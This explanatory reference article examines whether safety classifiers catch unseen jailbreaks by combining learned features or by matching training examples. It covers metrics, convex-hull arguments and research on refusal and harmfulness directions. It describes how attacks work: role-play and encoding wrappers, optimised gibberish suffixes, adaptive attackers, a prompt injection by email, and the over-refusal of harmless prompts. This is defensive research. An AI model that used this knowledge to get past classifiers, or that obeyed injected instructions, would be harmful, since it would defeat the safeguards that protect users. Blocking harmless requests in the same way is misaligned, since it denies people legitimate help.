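# Do safety classifiers catch new attacks by combining learned features or by matching stored examples?

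## What safety classifiers do and what makes an attack new

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input safe or unsafe before, or alongside, the main AI system's answer. AI companies run these classifiers next to their chatbots and coding assistants because determined attackers can get round a model that has only been trained to refuse harmful requests. *SoK*, a survey of these defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), calls the whole protective layer a guardrail. A guardrail takes in a prompt, the model's reply or the model's internal state, and returns either allow or block. If it returns block, the user sees a stock refusal. An attack, usually called a jailbreak, therefore has to get past both the guardrail and the main model's own training.

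Developers train a safety classifier on labelled examples of safe and unsafe inputs, but attackers keep writing inputs that nobody has labelled. How the classifier handles these depends on what it learned in training, and there are two broad accounts of that. In the first, feature combination, the classifier has learned features across many examples, such as a request for a dangerous procedure or a claim that the request is for a novel, and it adds up the evidence from the features it finds in an input. In the second, example matching, the classifier labels an input by its similarity to individual training examples.

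The difference affects what training data developers should collect. If classifiers combine features, developers should collect examples of each feature in many settings, and include both harmless and harmful requests in attack formats, so that the classifier learns which features matter. It can then catch a new attack made of familiar features without training on examples of that attack. If classifiers match stored examples, varied data helps only when one of the examples happens to be close to the next attack. Developers would do better to collect many close variants of each attack as it appears, and should expect the classifier to lag behind new attacks.

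Such classifiers already screen real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the classifiers that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's October 2026 model report, on its Transparency Hub, lists automated filters against help with chemical and biological weapons among the safeguards of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also covers classifiers for cyber misuse.

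### Four designs

The most direct design is a fine-tuned text classifier, which reads text and outputs a score for "unsafe". Developers take a model already trained on general text and train it further on labelled prompts. Wang and colleagues give PromptGuard and OpenAI's Moderation model as examples. A much cruder method, TF-IDF, counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and feeds the weighted counts to a simple statistical model. Researchers use it as a baseline because a classifier that can't beat it has probably learned little beyond vocabulary.

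A second design uses a language model as the guard. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) study such guards, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. The guard reads the user's query and a written policy that lists risk categories, then writes a verdict and the categories the query violates. The guard's probabilities can also provide a score. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compute one in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* by subtracting the log-probability of "safe" from that of "unsafe" at the point where Llama Guard gives its verdict. Kramár and colleagues instead prompt an ordinary Gemini model to act as the guard and read only its answer, so there is no threshold to adjust.

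A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model: the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a prompt. Write x_j for the activations at token j, taken from one layer of the model, and n for the number of tokens. The plainest probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison learns one weight for each number in x_j and averages over the prompt:

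f = (1/n) · Σ_j (w · x_j)

It then adds a constant b, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that value exceeds a threshold τ. Because the main model already computes the activations, the probe adds very little computation; Kramár and colleagues put the saving over a language-model guard at more than 10,000-fold. Other probes use the activations at only one token. Latent Guard, which Mishra and colleagues re-implement, has no learned weights. It measures how close a prompt's activations are to the average for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones, and flags the prompt if the harmful average is at least as close. It is not example matching, because it compares the prompt with these two averages rather than with individual examples.

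The fourth design trains a small classifier on text embeddings. A separate model turns the whole prompt into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the classifier learns to score those lists. Mishra and colleagues train embedding classifiers on the same prompts as their probes, so any difference in performance between the two is due to the representations they use.

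Whatever the classifier's design, its developers choose which scores lead to a block. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. In a 2026 post on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and says it made this margin larger than for earlier models. Developers can also set two thresholds. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which covers screening customers' fine-tuning data, a high score leads to rejection and a middling one to further review. Kramár and colleagues send the middling cases to a language model, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026)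 uses a similar two-stage cascade.

### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 200 unsafe inputs and 800 safe ones, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe inputs | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Safe inputs | 16 | 784 | 800 |

The detection rate is the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier flags, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. Many papers call it recall, and some report its complement, the miss rate or false-negative rate, here 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe inputs that the classifier flags, here 16 out of 800, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe, here 150 out of 166, or about 90%.

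Precision depends on the share of inputs that are unsafe, and test sets contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. If the same classifier screened a million inputs, 100 of them unsafe, it would catch 75 of the unsafe ones and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. This is why Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic so heavily.

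Both rates change with the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three unsafe inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.35, there are six pairs of one unsafe and one safe input. The unsafe input scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

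A classifier with a high AUC can still fail in use. With the threshold at 0.55, the classifier in this example catches two of the three unsafe inputs. If a new style of prompt lowers every score by 0.3, the AUC stays the same because the scores keep their order, but the classifier now catches only one unsafe input. Comparing two classifiers at their default thresholds can also mislead, because a classifier can always catch more unsafe inputs by flagging more inputs overall. Mishra and colleagues avoid this by setting each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the main model refuses, then comparing how many harmful prompts each monitor catches.

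### Request, wrapper and prompt injection

A jailbreak usually has two parts: the harmful request the attacker wants answered, and the wrapper, which is the text or encoding around the request that gets it past a safeguard. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) classify requests by hazard (such as violent crime or privacy) and attacks by mechanism (such as role-play or encoding). They treat the two as independent, so any mechanism can be combined with any hazard. Their benchmark starts from 264 bare requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and tests each system on them with and without a wrapper. The combinations can be arranged in a grid, with hazards down the side and wrappers along the top. A training set fills some of the cells.

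A role-play wrapper is not harmful in itself, so a question about bread inside one should still be labeled safe. But a classifier that flags all role-play will look excellent on a test where every wrapped prompt contains something harmful. Maple and colleagues face a similar problem when testing whole AI systems. Three of their five larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers to wrapped requests than to unwrapped ones. One explanation they offer is that those systems refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains, but they can't yet distinguish this from real robustness or from errors in their scoring. A test can guard against the problem by putting harmless requests in the same wrappers, and Mishra and colleagues rewrite both harmful and harmless requests.

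In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in data that the AI system reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The user is the victim rather than the attacker. Anthropic's model report gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for Claude to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Such instructions need not look harmful, because "forward these messages" is a legitimate request when it comes from the messages' owner. A classifier that receives the text without its source is therefore missing what makes the input unsafe. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat whether jailbreak guardrails also work on injections as a separate question.

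### Six ways for an attack to be new

When someone says that a classifier does or doesn't catch unseen attacks, "unseen" may mean any of the following.

| Kind of novelty | What is new to the classifier | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| New example of a known attack | Only the particular text | Another prompt from a role-play template that is in the training data |
| New variant | The wording or details of the wrapper | The same kind of role-play, reworded, with a different character |
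| New combination of known parts | The pairing | Role-play and encoding together, where training had each alone |
| New family | The method | An encoded request, where training had no encodings |
| New data source | Who wrote, collected and labelled the inputs | Prompts from another product or another research dataset |
| Adaptive attacker | Inputs chosen because they get past this classifier | Repeated attempts, each revised after a block |

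Good results are easiest to get in the first row. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for queries about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic built using indicators from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, caught 94.8% of such queries in tests and raised no false alarms. Axios also says that one list of synthetic prompts was used for both training and testing, so the figure is evidence about new examples of known kinds and probably about little else.

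The boundaries between rows depend on how finely someone sorts attacks. The taxonomy that Maple and colleagues use has four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms. Removing one mechanism from training leaves its close relatives in, while removing a whole family takes them out too. A researcher could fairly describe either experiment as a test on a new family.

A publicly known attack can still be new to a classifier. Kramár and colleagues test their probes on harmful cyber requests that use published jailbreak methods, which they call pre-existing jailbreaks. None of these attacks were in the probes' training data. The rows also aren't in order of difficulty. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 8.6% of plain, short attacks and only 2.4% of the published jailbreaks, while the simple averaging probe described earlier missed 13.7% and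 70.5%. A third test set is called adaptive red teaming, but in its final form a language model rewrites each attack once, as a story, with no feedback from the probe. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks. Since they weren't adapted to the probe, the test belongs with new variants or new families.

A new data source can change the safe inputs as much as the unsafe ones. Kramár and colleagues train on ordinary traffic from one Google product and test on traffic from another, so they also test whether the false-positive rate holds up. Length alone can make a classifier fail. When the researchers placed harmful requests inside very long passages of code, a probe that averages its scores across all tokens missed 99% of them, because a few high scores barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe with the same training that instead takes the highest value of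 a running average missed under 2%, but it flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. Failures like this one come from how the probe combines its scores, so they aren't evidence that classifiers either combine learned features or match stored examples.

The safety policy can also change. Liu and colleagues tested language-model guards trained on a general safety policy against a policy for financial services, where the same words may fall under different prohibitions. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of one guard, Google's ShieldGemma-9B, fell from 0.84 to 0.70. An unseen policy could count as a seventh kind of novelty, but it changes the meaning of "unsafe" and so tests a different skill.

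Unlike all of these, an adaptive attacker cannot be represented by a fixed test set. In the internal test described in Anthropic's system card, the attacker is a language model with its own refusals removed. It may call the protected model up to 400 times, is told when a classifier has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Anthropic reports a very low success rate against Claude Opus 5 under these conditions. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs, with roughly 100 hours, completed one of the harmful tasks by tailoring their prompts to it, but found no method that worked across tasks. Such results apply only to the amount of effort tested, because an attacker with more attempts can do no worse and may well succeed after the first 400 fail.

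## Two meanings of interpolation and extrapolation

Researchers often describe a model's response to new inputs as interpolation or extrapolation, but they use these words in two senses. The first is about where the new input lies, among the training examples or beyond them. The second is about how the model gets its answer. In this second sense, "it only interpolates" is a complaint that the model blends the answers of nearby training examples and has learned nothing that it could apply further away. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that the debate over interpolation and extrapolation has become a proxy for whether such models understand anything, and that a lack of shared terminology has confused it. Separately, a model is said to be in the "interpolation regime" if it fits its training data without error.

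### Inside and outside the convex hull

The meaning that concerns location has an exact definition. Suppose a classifier scores every prompt on two features, each from 0 to 1. The first, r, is how heavily the prompt relies on role-play, and the second, h, is how openly it asks for something harmful. The training set has three prompts:

| Training prompt | r | h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question about baking bread | 0 | 0 | Safe |
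| The same question inside an elaborate role-play | 1 | 0 | Safe |
| A blunt harmful request | 0 | 1 | Unsafe |

A convex combination of these points is a weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The convex hull is the set of all such averages, which here is the triangle with the three prompts at its corners. A new prompt that makes a fairly open harmful request in a light role-play, with r = 0.3 and h = 0.6, lies inside the triangle because

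(0.3, 0.6) = 0.1 · (0, 0) + 0.3 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 1)

A blunt harmful request inside an elaborate role-play, at (1, 1), lies outside the hull. To reach it, the second and third prompts would each need a weight of 1, so the weights would add up to at least 2 instead of 1. Classifying a test point inside the hull is interpolation, and classifying one outside it is extrapolation. The same check works in any number of dimensions. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) use a computer to search for weights that reproduce the new point. If no such weights exist, the point is outside the hull.

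*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) divides the region outside the convex hull in two. If negative weights are allowed, the averages fill the flat space that runs through the training points, called their affine hull. In the example this is the entire plane, so (1, 1), a new combination of known parts, is ordinary extrapolation. But if no training prompt had used role-play, all the training points would lie on the line r = 0, and any role-play prompt would leave that line in a direction in which the training data never vary. Ord calls this hyperpolation, and an attack from a new family can be a case of it. Most researchers call both cases extrapolation.

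### Why nearly every point is outside in high dimensions

With two features, a few well-placed examples enclose most of the space. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples. Image models work well with far more dimensions than that, so they conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise.

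They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly at random from a ball in d dimensions, which they attribute to Bárány and Füredi (1988). In their statement of it, as d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

and approaches 0 if N is below that threshold. For d = 100 the threshold is 2^50 / 100, or about 11 trillion examples.

The real requirement is far larger. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) prove in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that, in high dimension d, it takes about (d / 2x)^(d/2) points for a new one to fall inside their convex hull with probability e^(−x). For d = 100, an even chance (x ≈ 0.69) requires roughly 10^93 points. With 11 trillion points, the chance is about one in a trillion. Balestriero and colleagues therefore seem to have misstated the theorem, but the correction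 strengthens their case.

Real data don't fill a ball evenly, and they might vary in few enough ways to escape the problem. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data. When the points lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, the number of examples needed stayed the same however many dimensions surrounded it. The number grew exponentially with the dimension of the space when the points lay along a single curve that wound through all the dimensions, even though one number is enough to locate a point on the curve. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the dimension of the data's affine hull, the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data.

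They also looked at the embeddings that ResNet18, an image-recognition network, computes for three standard image collections. Each embedding has 512 numbers, of which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the training hull for the version of the network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Image collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
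| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The shares for the full embeddings can't be higher than those for 30 numbers. If a point is a weighted average of training points, it remains the same weighted average when some coordinates are deleted from all of them. Deleting coordinates can therefore bring a point into the hull but never push one out.

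A point can lie outside the hull and still be close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the training hull, but that the extent of the extrapolation is only about 27% of the hull's diameter. That limits how much a model's decision boundary can go wrong between the training data and the test images.

### Closeness to the training data

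Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts these facts about high dimensions but thinks Balestriero and colleagues looked in the wrong space. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and studied the last hidden layer, the 128 numbers from which each network computes its answer. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then approximately reconstructs them. With 4 or 8 numbers, the original network classified the reconstructions about as accurately as the real values. In these compressed spaces, nearly all test images lay inside the training hull.

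The claim that test points lie inside is true of a compressed description of the last hidden layer, not of the layer's 128 raw numbers. A point can be inside in one and outside in the other because the compression is nonlinear. For example, suppose we describe a quantity t by the pair (t, t²). If the training examples are t = 0 and t = 1, then t = 0.5 is between them. But as pairs, the training examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the new point (0.5, 0.25) isn't on the line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot makes the same point with two simulated neurons that respond to different stretches of a line.

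Balestriero and colleagues had already raised a difficulty for this kind of reply: interpolation in a compressed space may be a product of the compression itself. They took the corners of a cube in many dimensions, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, and used eight common methods to draw them in two dimensions. Many of the corners then appeared to be surrounded by others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this by showing that the compressed numbers keep the information needed for classification, but it doesn't show that the network itself works in those coordinates.

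His other finding depends less on this dispute. In the 16-number space, only about half of the test images lay inside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of a correct answer. Distance was the better predictor. The networks usually classified images correctly when they were close to the training data but outside the hull, and the effect of hull membership wasn't reliable across networks and datasets. Distance also predicted accuracy in the original 128-number space. The main exceptions were the simpler networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway, and these exceptions occurred only with some measures of distance.

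Hull membership isn't always uninformative. Barbiero and colleagues tested three standard classifiers on 109 datasets and compared F1 scores inside and outside the training hull:

| Classifier | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

But points outside a hull also tend to be further from the training data, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of being outside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues note that a point just outside the hull may be easier than one inside it where the training data are sparse.

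*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports results that agree with Bonnasse-Gahot's, from a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones. The network did relatively well on seven of the ten digits and badly on 6, 7 and 9, and its accuracy was higher where the printed digits were more similar to the training data. The similarity measure compares how two inputs would change the network's parameters in training, not how alike they look. The test used only ten printed images of each digit, so this is slight evidence.

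Distance also depends on the choice of space. In binary, 0111111 and 1000000 are the consecutive numbers 63 and 64, yet they differ in every digit, while 0000000 and 1000000 differ in one digit and are 64 apart. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) uses this mismatch to study a language model trained on binary arithmetic. One experiment withheld a block of 4,096 problems with similar digits, and another withheld 4,096 problems with similar values. The model did better when the withheld problems had similar digits. According to the paper, this is because the model first converts digits into values. Problems with similar digits are then scattered among familiar ones, so the model can interpolate, whereas problems with similar values stay grouped together with no familiar ones among them. The paper didn't test safety classifiers, but one could fill gaps in the same way when a researcher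 withholds prompts with similar wording.

### Where a prompt lies and how the classifier judges it

For a safety classifier, the choice of space alone can determine whether a prompt counts as interpolation or extrapolation. A probe typically reads thousands of activations for each token. If it has fewer training prompts than activations, the hull has no volume in that space, and as Barbiero and colleagues point out, a new point will almost never land in it. Even another prompt from a role-play template in the training data then counts as extrapolation. But the probe reduces those activations to a single score, and almost any prompt's score will fall between the lowest and highest in training, so the same prompt counts as interpolation when measured by its score. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) addresses the ambiguity by defining interpolation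 as an input lying inside the hull in the network's learned feature space.

The terms can also apply to whole data sources. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) treats each training source as a point and a mixture of sources as a point between them. Suppose encoded prompts make up 20% of one source and 60% of another, and the two are otherwise alike. A product where they make up 40% requires interpolation, and one where they make up 90% requires extrapolation, even if every prompt is of a familiar kind.

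In the three-prompt example, the new attack is interpolation in feature space but extrapolation in text space. The harmful request in a light role-play, at (0.3, 0.6), combines two things that the training set has only separately, but it lies inside the hull in the space of r and h. A TF-IDF classifier can instead represent the prompts as text, with one dimension for every possible word and every pair of adjacent words. Where the role-play meets the request, the new prompt will almost certainly contain a pair of words that no training prompt has. All three training prompts have a zero in that dimension, and so does every average of them, so the new prompt lies outside the hull. The feature-space result depends on r and h being matters of degree. If each could only be 0 or 1, the combination would be at (1, 1), which is outside the hull in feature space too.

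We also can't tell from the prompt's location how the classifier reached its verdict. Suppose two classifiers are trained on the same three prompts. One combines features. It gives role-play a weight of zero, because the bread question was safe with and without it, and flags any prompt with h above 0.5. The other matches examples by copying the label of the nearest training prompt. Both flag the prompt at (0.3, 0.6), which is 0.5 away from the blunt harmful request and further from the other two. They agree everywhere inside the triangle, except on the line h = 0.5, where the nearest-prompt rule has ties. They also agree at some points outside it, such as (0.2, 1). But at (1, 0.9), an elaborate role-play around a nearly blunt request, feature combination gives "unsafe" and example matching gives "safe", because the nearest training prompt is the bread question in its role-play. With more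 training prompts, the two could disagree inside the hull as well.

It is easy to confuse where a point lies with how a model classifies it. Barbiero and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that a model interpolates known data when a point is inside the hull, which infers the model's method from the point's location. Bonnasse-Gahot takes the fall in accuracy with distance from the training data as typical of interpolation. Example matching should produce that fall, but a classifier that combines features can also get worse far from its training data, for instance because it encounters feature values that were absent from training.

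A network's design doesn't determine which method it uses either. Freeborn describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2017) in which networks learned random labels for their training data, which they could only do by memorising examples, while networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real. The rest of this reference is therefore about how safety classifiers classify prompts, and the useful evidence will come from prompts like the one at (1, 0.9), where the two methods give different answers.

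## The case that classifiers combine learned features

In the three-prompt example, feature combination caught the nearly blunt request inside an elaborate role-play because it gave role-play no weight. The general form of that rule is an additive score. Suppose a classifier measures n features of a prompt, f_1 to f_n, each from 0 (absent) to 1 (plainly present). It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability p that the prompt is unsafe:

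s = b + w_1 · f_1 + … + w_n · f_n

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second line is the logistic function, which turns a total of 0 into a probability of 0.5. As an example, suppose b is −4 and a prompt contains a scene for a novel, an instruction to the model to ignore its rules and a request for a dangerous procedure.

| Feature | Weight | Value in this prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a dangerous procedure | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
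| Tells the model to ignore its rules | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sets the request in a story | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 7, so s = 3 and p is about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the prompt. A question about bread in the same wrapper lacks the first contribution, so s is −1.5, p is about 0.18, and the classifier lets it through.

The training data doesn't have to contain this combination. A feature's weight depends on every training prompt that has the feature, whatever else the prompt contains. Plain dangerous requests can set the first weight, while harmless stories and harmless orders to ignore the rules help set the other two. Twenty features, each present or absent, can combine in about a million ways, but the classifier has only 21 numbers to learn.

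This works only if the classifier can still detect each feature in its new setting. If an encoding cut the first value from 0.9 to 0.1, s would fall to −1 and the classifier would miss the request. The features must also sometimes appear separately in the training data. If every prompt with an instruction to ignore the model's rules also contained a dangerous request, the data wouldn't determine how to divide the weight between the two features. And in a plain sum, a feature can't raise the harm score in one setting and lower it in another unless an earlier layer has already combined the feature and its setting into a separate feature.

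The linear probe described earlier has this form, with activations as its features, and so does a TF-IDF classifier that uses logistic regression. The formula alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier catches new attacks by combining learned features. For that to be true, the features must also be general enough to appear in attacks absent from its training data.

### Directions for harmfulness and refusal

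The main evidence that such features exist comes from studies of language model activations. None of these studies was designed to compare feature combination with example matching, so their relevance to the question is an inference.

A feature can be a direction in a model's activation space. To find one, researchers subtract the model's average activations over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones. The difference gives a direction from the harmless average to the harmful one, and a prompt's value on the feature is how far its activations lie along that direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction of this kind that controls refusal. When they added it to a model's activations, the model refused harmless instructions, and when they removed it, the model complied with harmful ones.

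If every attack family worked through its own mechanism, a classifier might need a separate feature for each. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) looked for a common mechanism in four chat models, starting with 25 jailbreak types and 352 harmful requests. For each of the 12 to 14 types they kept for a given model, they averaged the difference in activations between each request with the jailbreak added and the same request without it. They compared the resulting "jailbreak vectors" by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

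Subtracting the vector for one type of attack from the model's activations also stopped attacks of other types. Between 0% and 14% of previously successful attacks still worked, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% when Ball and colleagues subtracted a random vector of the same size. Even the vector for GCG, a method that appends computer-optimised gibberish to a request, stopped every attack on the three models they tried it on. But they left out multi-turn attacks and encodings such as Base64, where I would least expect a shared mechanism.

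Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, computed the refusal direction from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, then ran four attack methods on 400 harmful requests against three models. The methods were GCG, rewriting by another language model, a genetic search over prompts, and a set of human-written templates. All four moved the activations partly in the direction opposite to refusal, by far more than chance would explain. When the researchers reset the refusal feature to its average value on the same requests without an attack, nearly all the attacks stopped working.

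This result is a problem for classifiers because a probe that measures the refusal direction would get low values on the prompts it has to catch. Shared geometry helps only if the classifier uses something that the attacks leave unchanged, or treats the shift itself as a feature. *JBShield* (2025) does the latter. Its detector checks a prompt for a "toxic" concept and a separate "jailbreak" concept, which is derived by comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones.

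*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a candidate for a learned harmfulness feature. The study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the instruction token, harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted mostly lay closer to other harmful requests, but at the formatting token they lay closer to harmless requests that the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the instruction token and the refusal direction from the formatting token had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

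To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request pushed the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In successful jailbreaks, gibberish suffixes and templates lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the activations stayed on the harmful side of the harmfulness measure. Persuasion attacks, which rewrite a request with arguments for answering it, sometimes moved the activations to the harmless side.

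Ball and colleagues found that most effective jailbreaks reduce harmfulness too. Part of the disagreement may come from their measuring it at the end-of-instruction tag in the middle layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that, in five model families, the harmfulness and refusal directions are tightly coupled at mid-depth and diverge most in late layers. In the middle of the network, a loss of refusal could therefore look like a loss of harmfulness. Position in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens and still found a reduction, though a smaller one in most models. The choice of layer matters when building a probe, and Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding the layer where safe and unsafe concepts separate best.

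*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) extends the evidence for shared geometry to a model that takes images as well as text. A direction computed from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals in one harm category substantially reduced attack success in four others. Directions also transferred between three datasets, but all three used the same kind of image attack. The results are therefore evidence of transfer to new harm categories and data sources, but not to new attack families.

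*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) comes closer to testing new attack families. Its defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. The defence selects the features that change when a wrapper surrounds a harmful request, then shifts them back. Across four models and twelve attacks, it worked better than the equivalent shift on raw activations, particularly for attacks unlike those used to select the features. This result fits an account based on separable features, although the method changes the model's behaviour rather than classifying anything. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* argues, by contrast, that refusal and harmful compliance appear to depend on structure spread across the activations, which standard sparse autoencoders fit poorly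 because they treat features as independent.

### ConceptGuard

ConceptGuard builds a classifier from sparse features. In its first version, *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the first block of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, using 1,500 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Of the autoencoder's 8,192 features, only 473 were active enough to keep. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to label these by the words that activated them most strongly, and sorted them into 339 "junk" features and 134 "rich" ones. One junk feature responded to the word "here" in a stock opening the researchers had added to every prompt. One rich feature responded to talk of crime, police and evasion.

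A feature "fires" when its activation exceeds a threshold, and the classifier applies a rule to the rich features that fire. Aswal and Hudelot tested several rules on 250 harmful prompts from a fourth collection and 250 harmless ones written by GPT-4.1, all reworded as indirect questions.

| Rule for flagging a prompt | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any rich feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
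| At least 8 firings across the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 different features fire on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| All 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, for comparison | 39.2% | 0% |

The second rule adds up the features, giving each the same weight. The third computes this kind of sum at each token and keeps the highest. Almost any prompt makes at least one of the 134 features fire, so a single firing is weak evidence of harm, but eight features firing on the same token separate harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well. The features also generalized to a collection that was not used to train the autoencoder.

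A classifier that blocks more than a fifth of harmless prompts would be unusable as a safeguard. Llama Guard caught far fewer attacks but raised no false alarms, so a fair comparison would set both classifiers to the same false-positive rate. Aswal and Hudelot also searched for the best thresholds and rule settings, apparently on the test prompts, which would inflate the results. Any method of this kind is also limited by its sparse autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of sparse autoencoder has built-in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these affect which concepts it can detect. The list of 134 features therefore depends partly on the type of autoencoder used.

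### Harm-tracking and surface features

Feature combination comes in two versions. In the harm-tracking version, the feature with the largest weight measures whether the prompt asks for something dangerous, however the attacker words it. In the surface version, that feature measures something like crime vocabulary, which correlates with harm in the training data. Both versions use the same sum and can flag a new combination of familiar parts. But if an attacker puts the dangerous request from the first example into bland technical language, the harm-tracking feature should stay near 0.9 while the surface feature drops towards 0. The surface version then misses the attack because the wrapper's contribution of 2.5 is too small to offset the constant of −4. The surface version may also flag a historian's question about how the police caught a burglar.

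The directions described above could be of either kind. Yu and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless instructions from separate datasets, which could differ in topic and style as well as in harm. Ball and colleagues controlled for this better by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words and sentence structure. The activations for the two sets still separated along a line. Zhao and colleagues looked at activations at the end of the instruction and found that harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, tended to group with other harmless requests. Vocabulary alone doesn't easily explain either result.

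However, Zhao and colleagues describe work by Yeo and colleagues (2025) in which a sparse autoencoder's harmfulness features often corresponded to dangerous trigger words. ConceptGuard's rich features may also correspond to such words. Aswal and Hudelot took them from the network's first block, which tends to hold simple features, and trained the autoencoder only on harmful prompts. A person can interpret a feature for talk of crime and police, but the autoencoder was not trained to distinguish planning a crime from reading about one.

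Activations therefore seem to contain both kinds of feature, and a classifier trained on them could use either. Researchers can test which it uses by changing the wording in controlled ways.

### Attacks without the familiar direction

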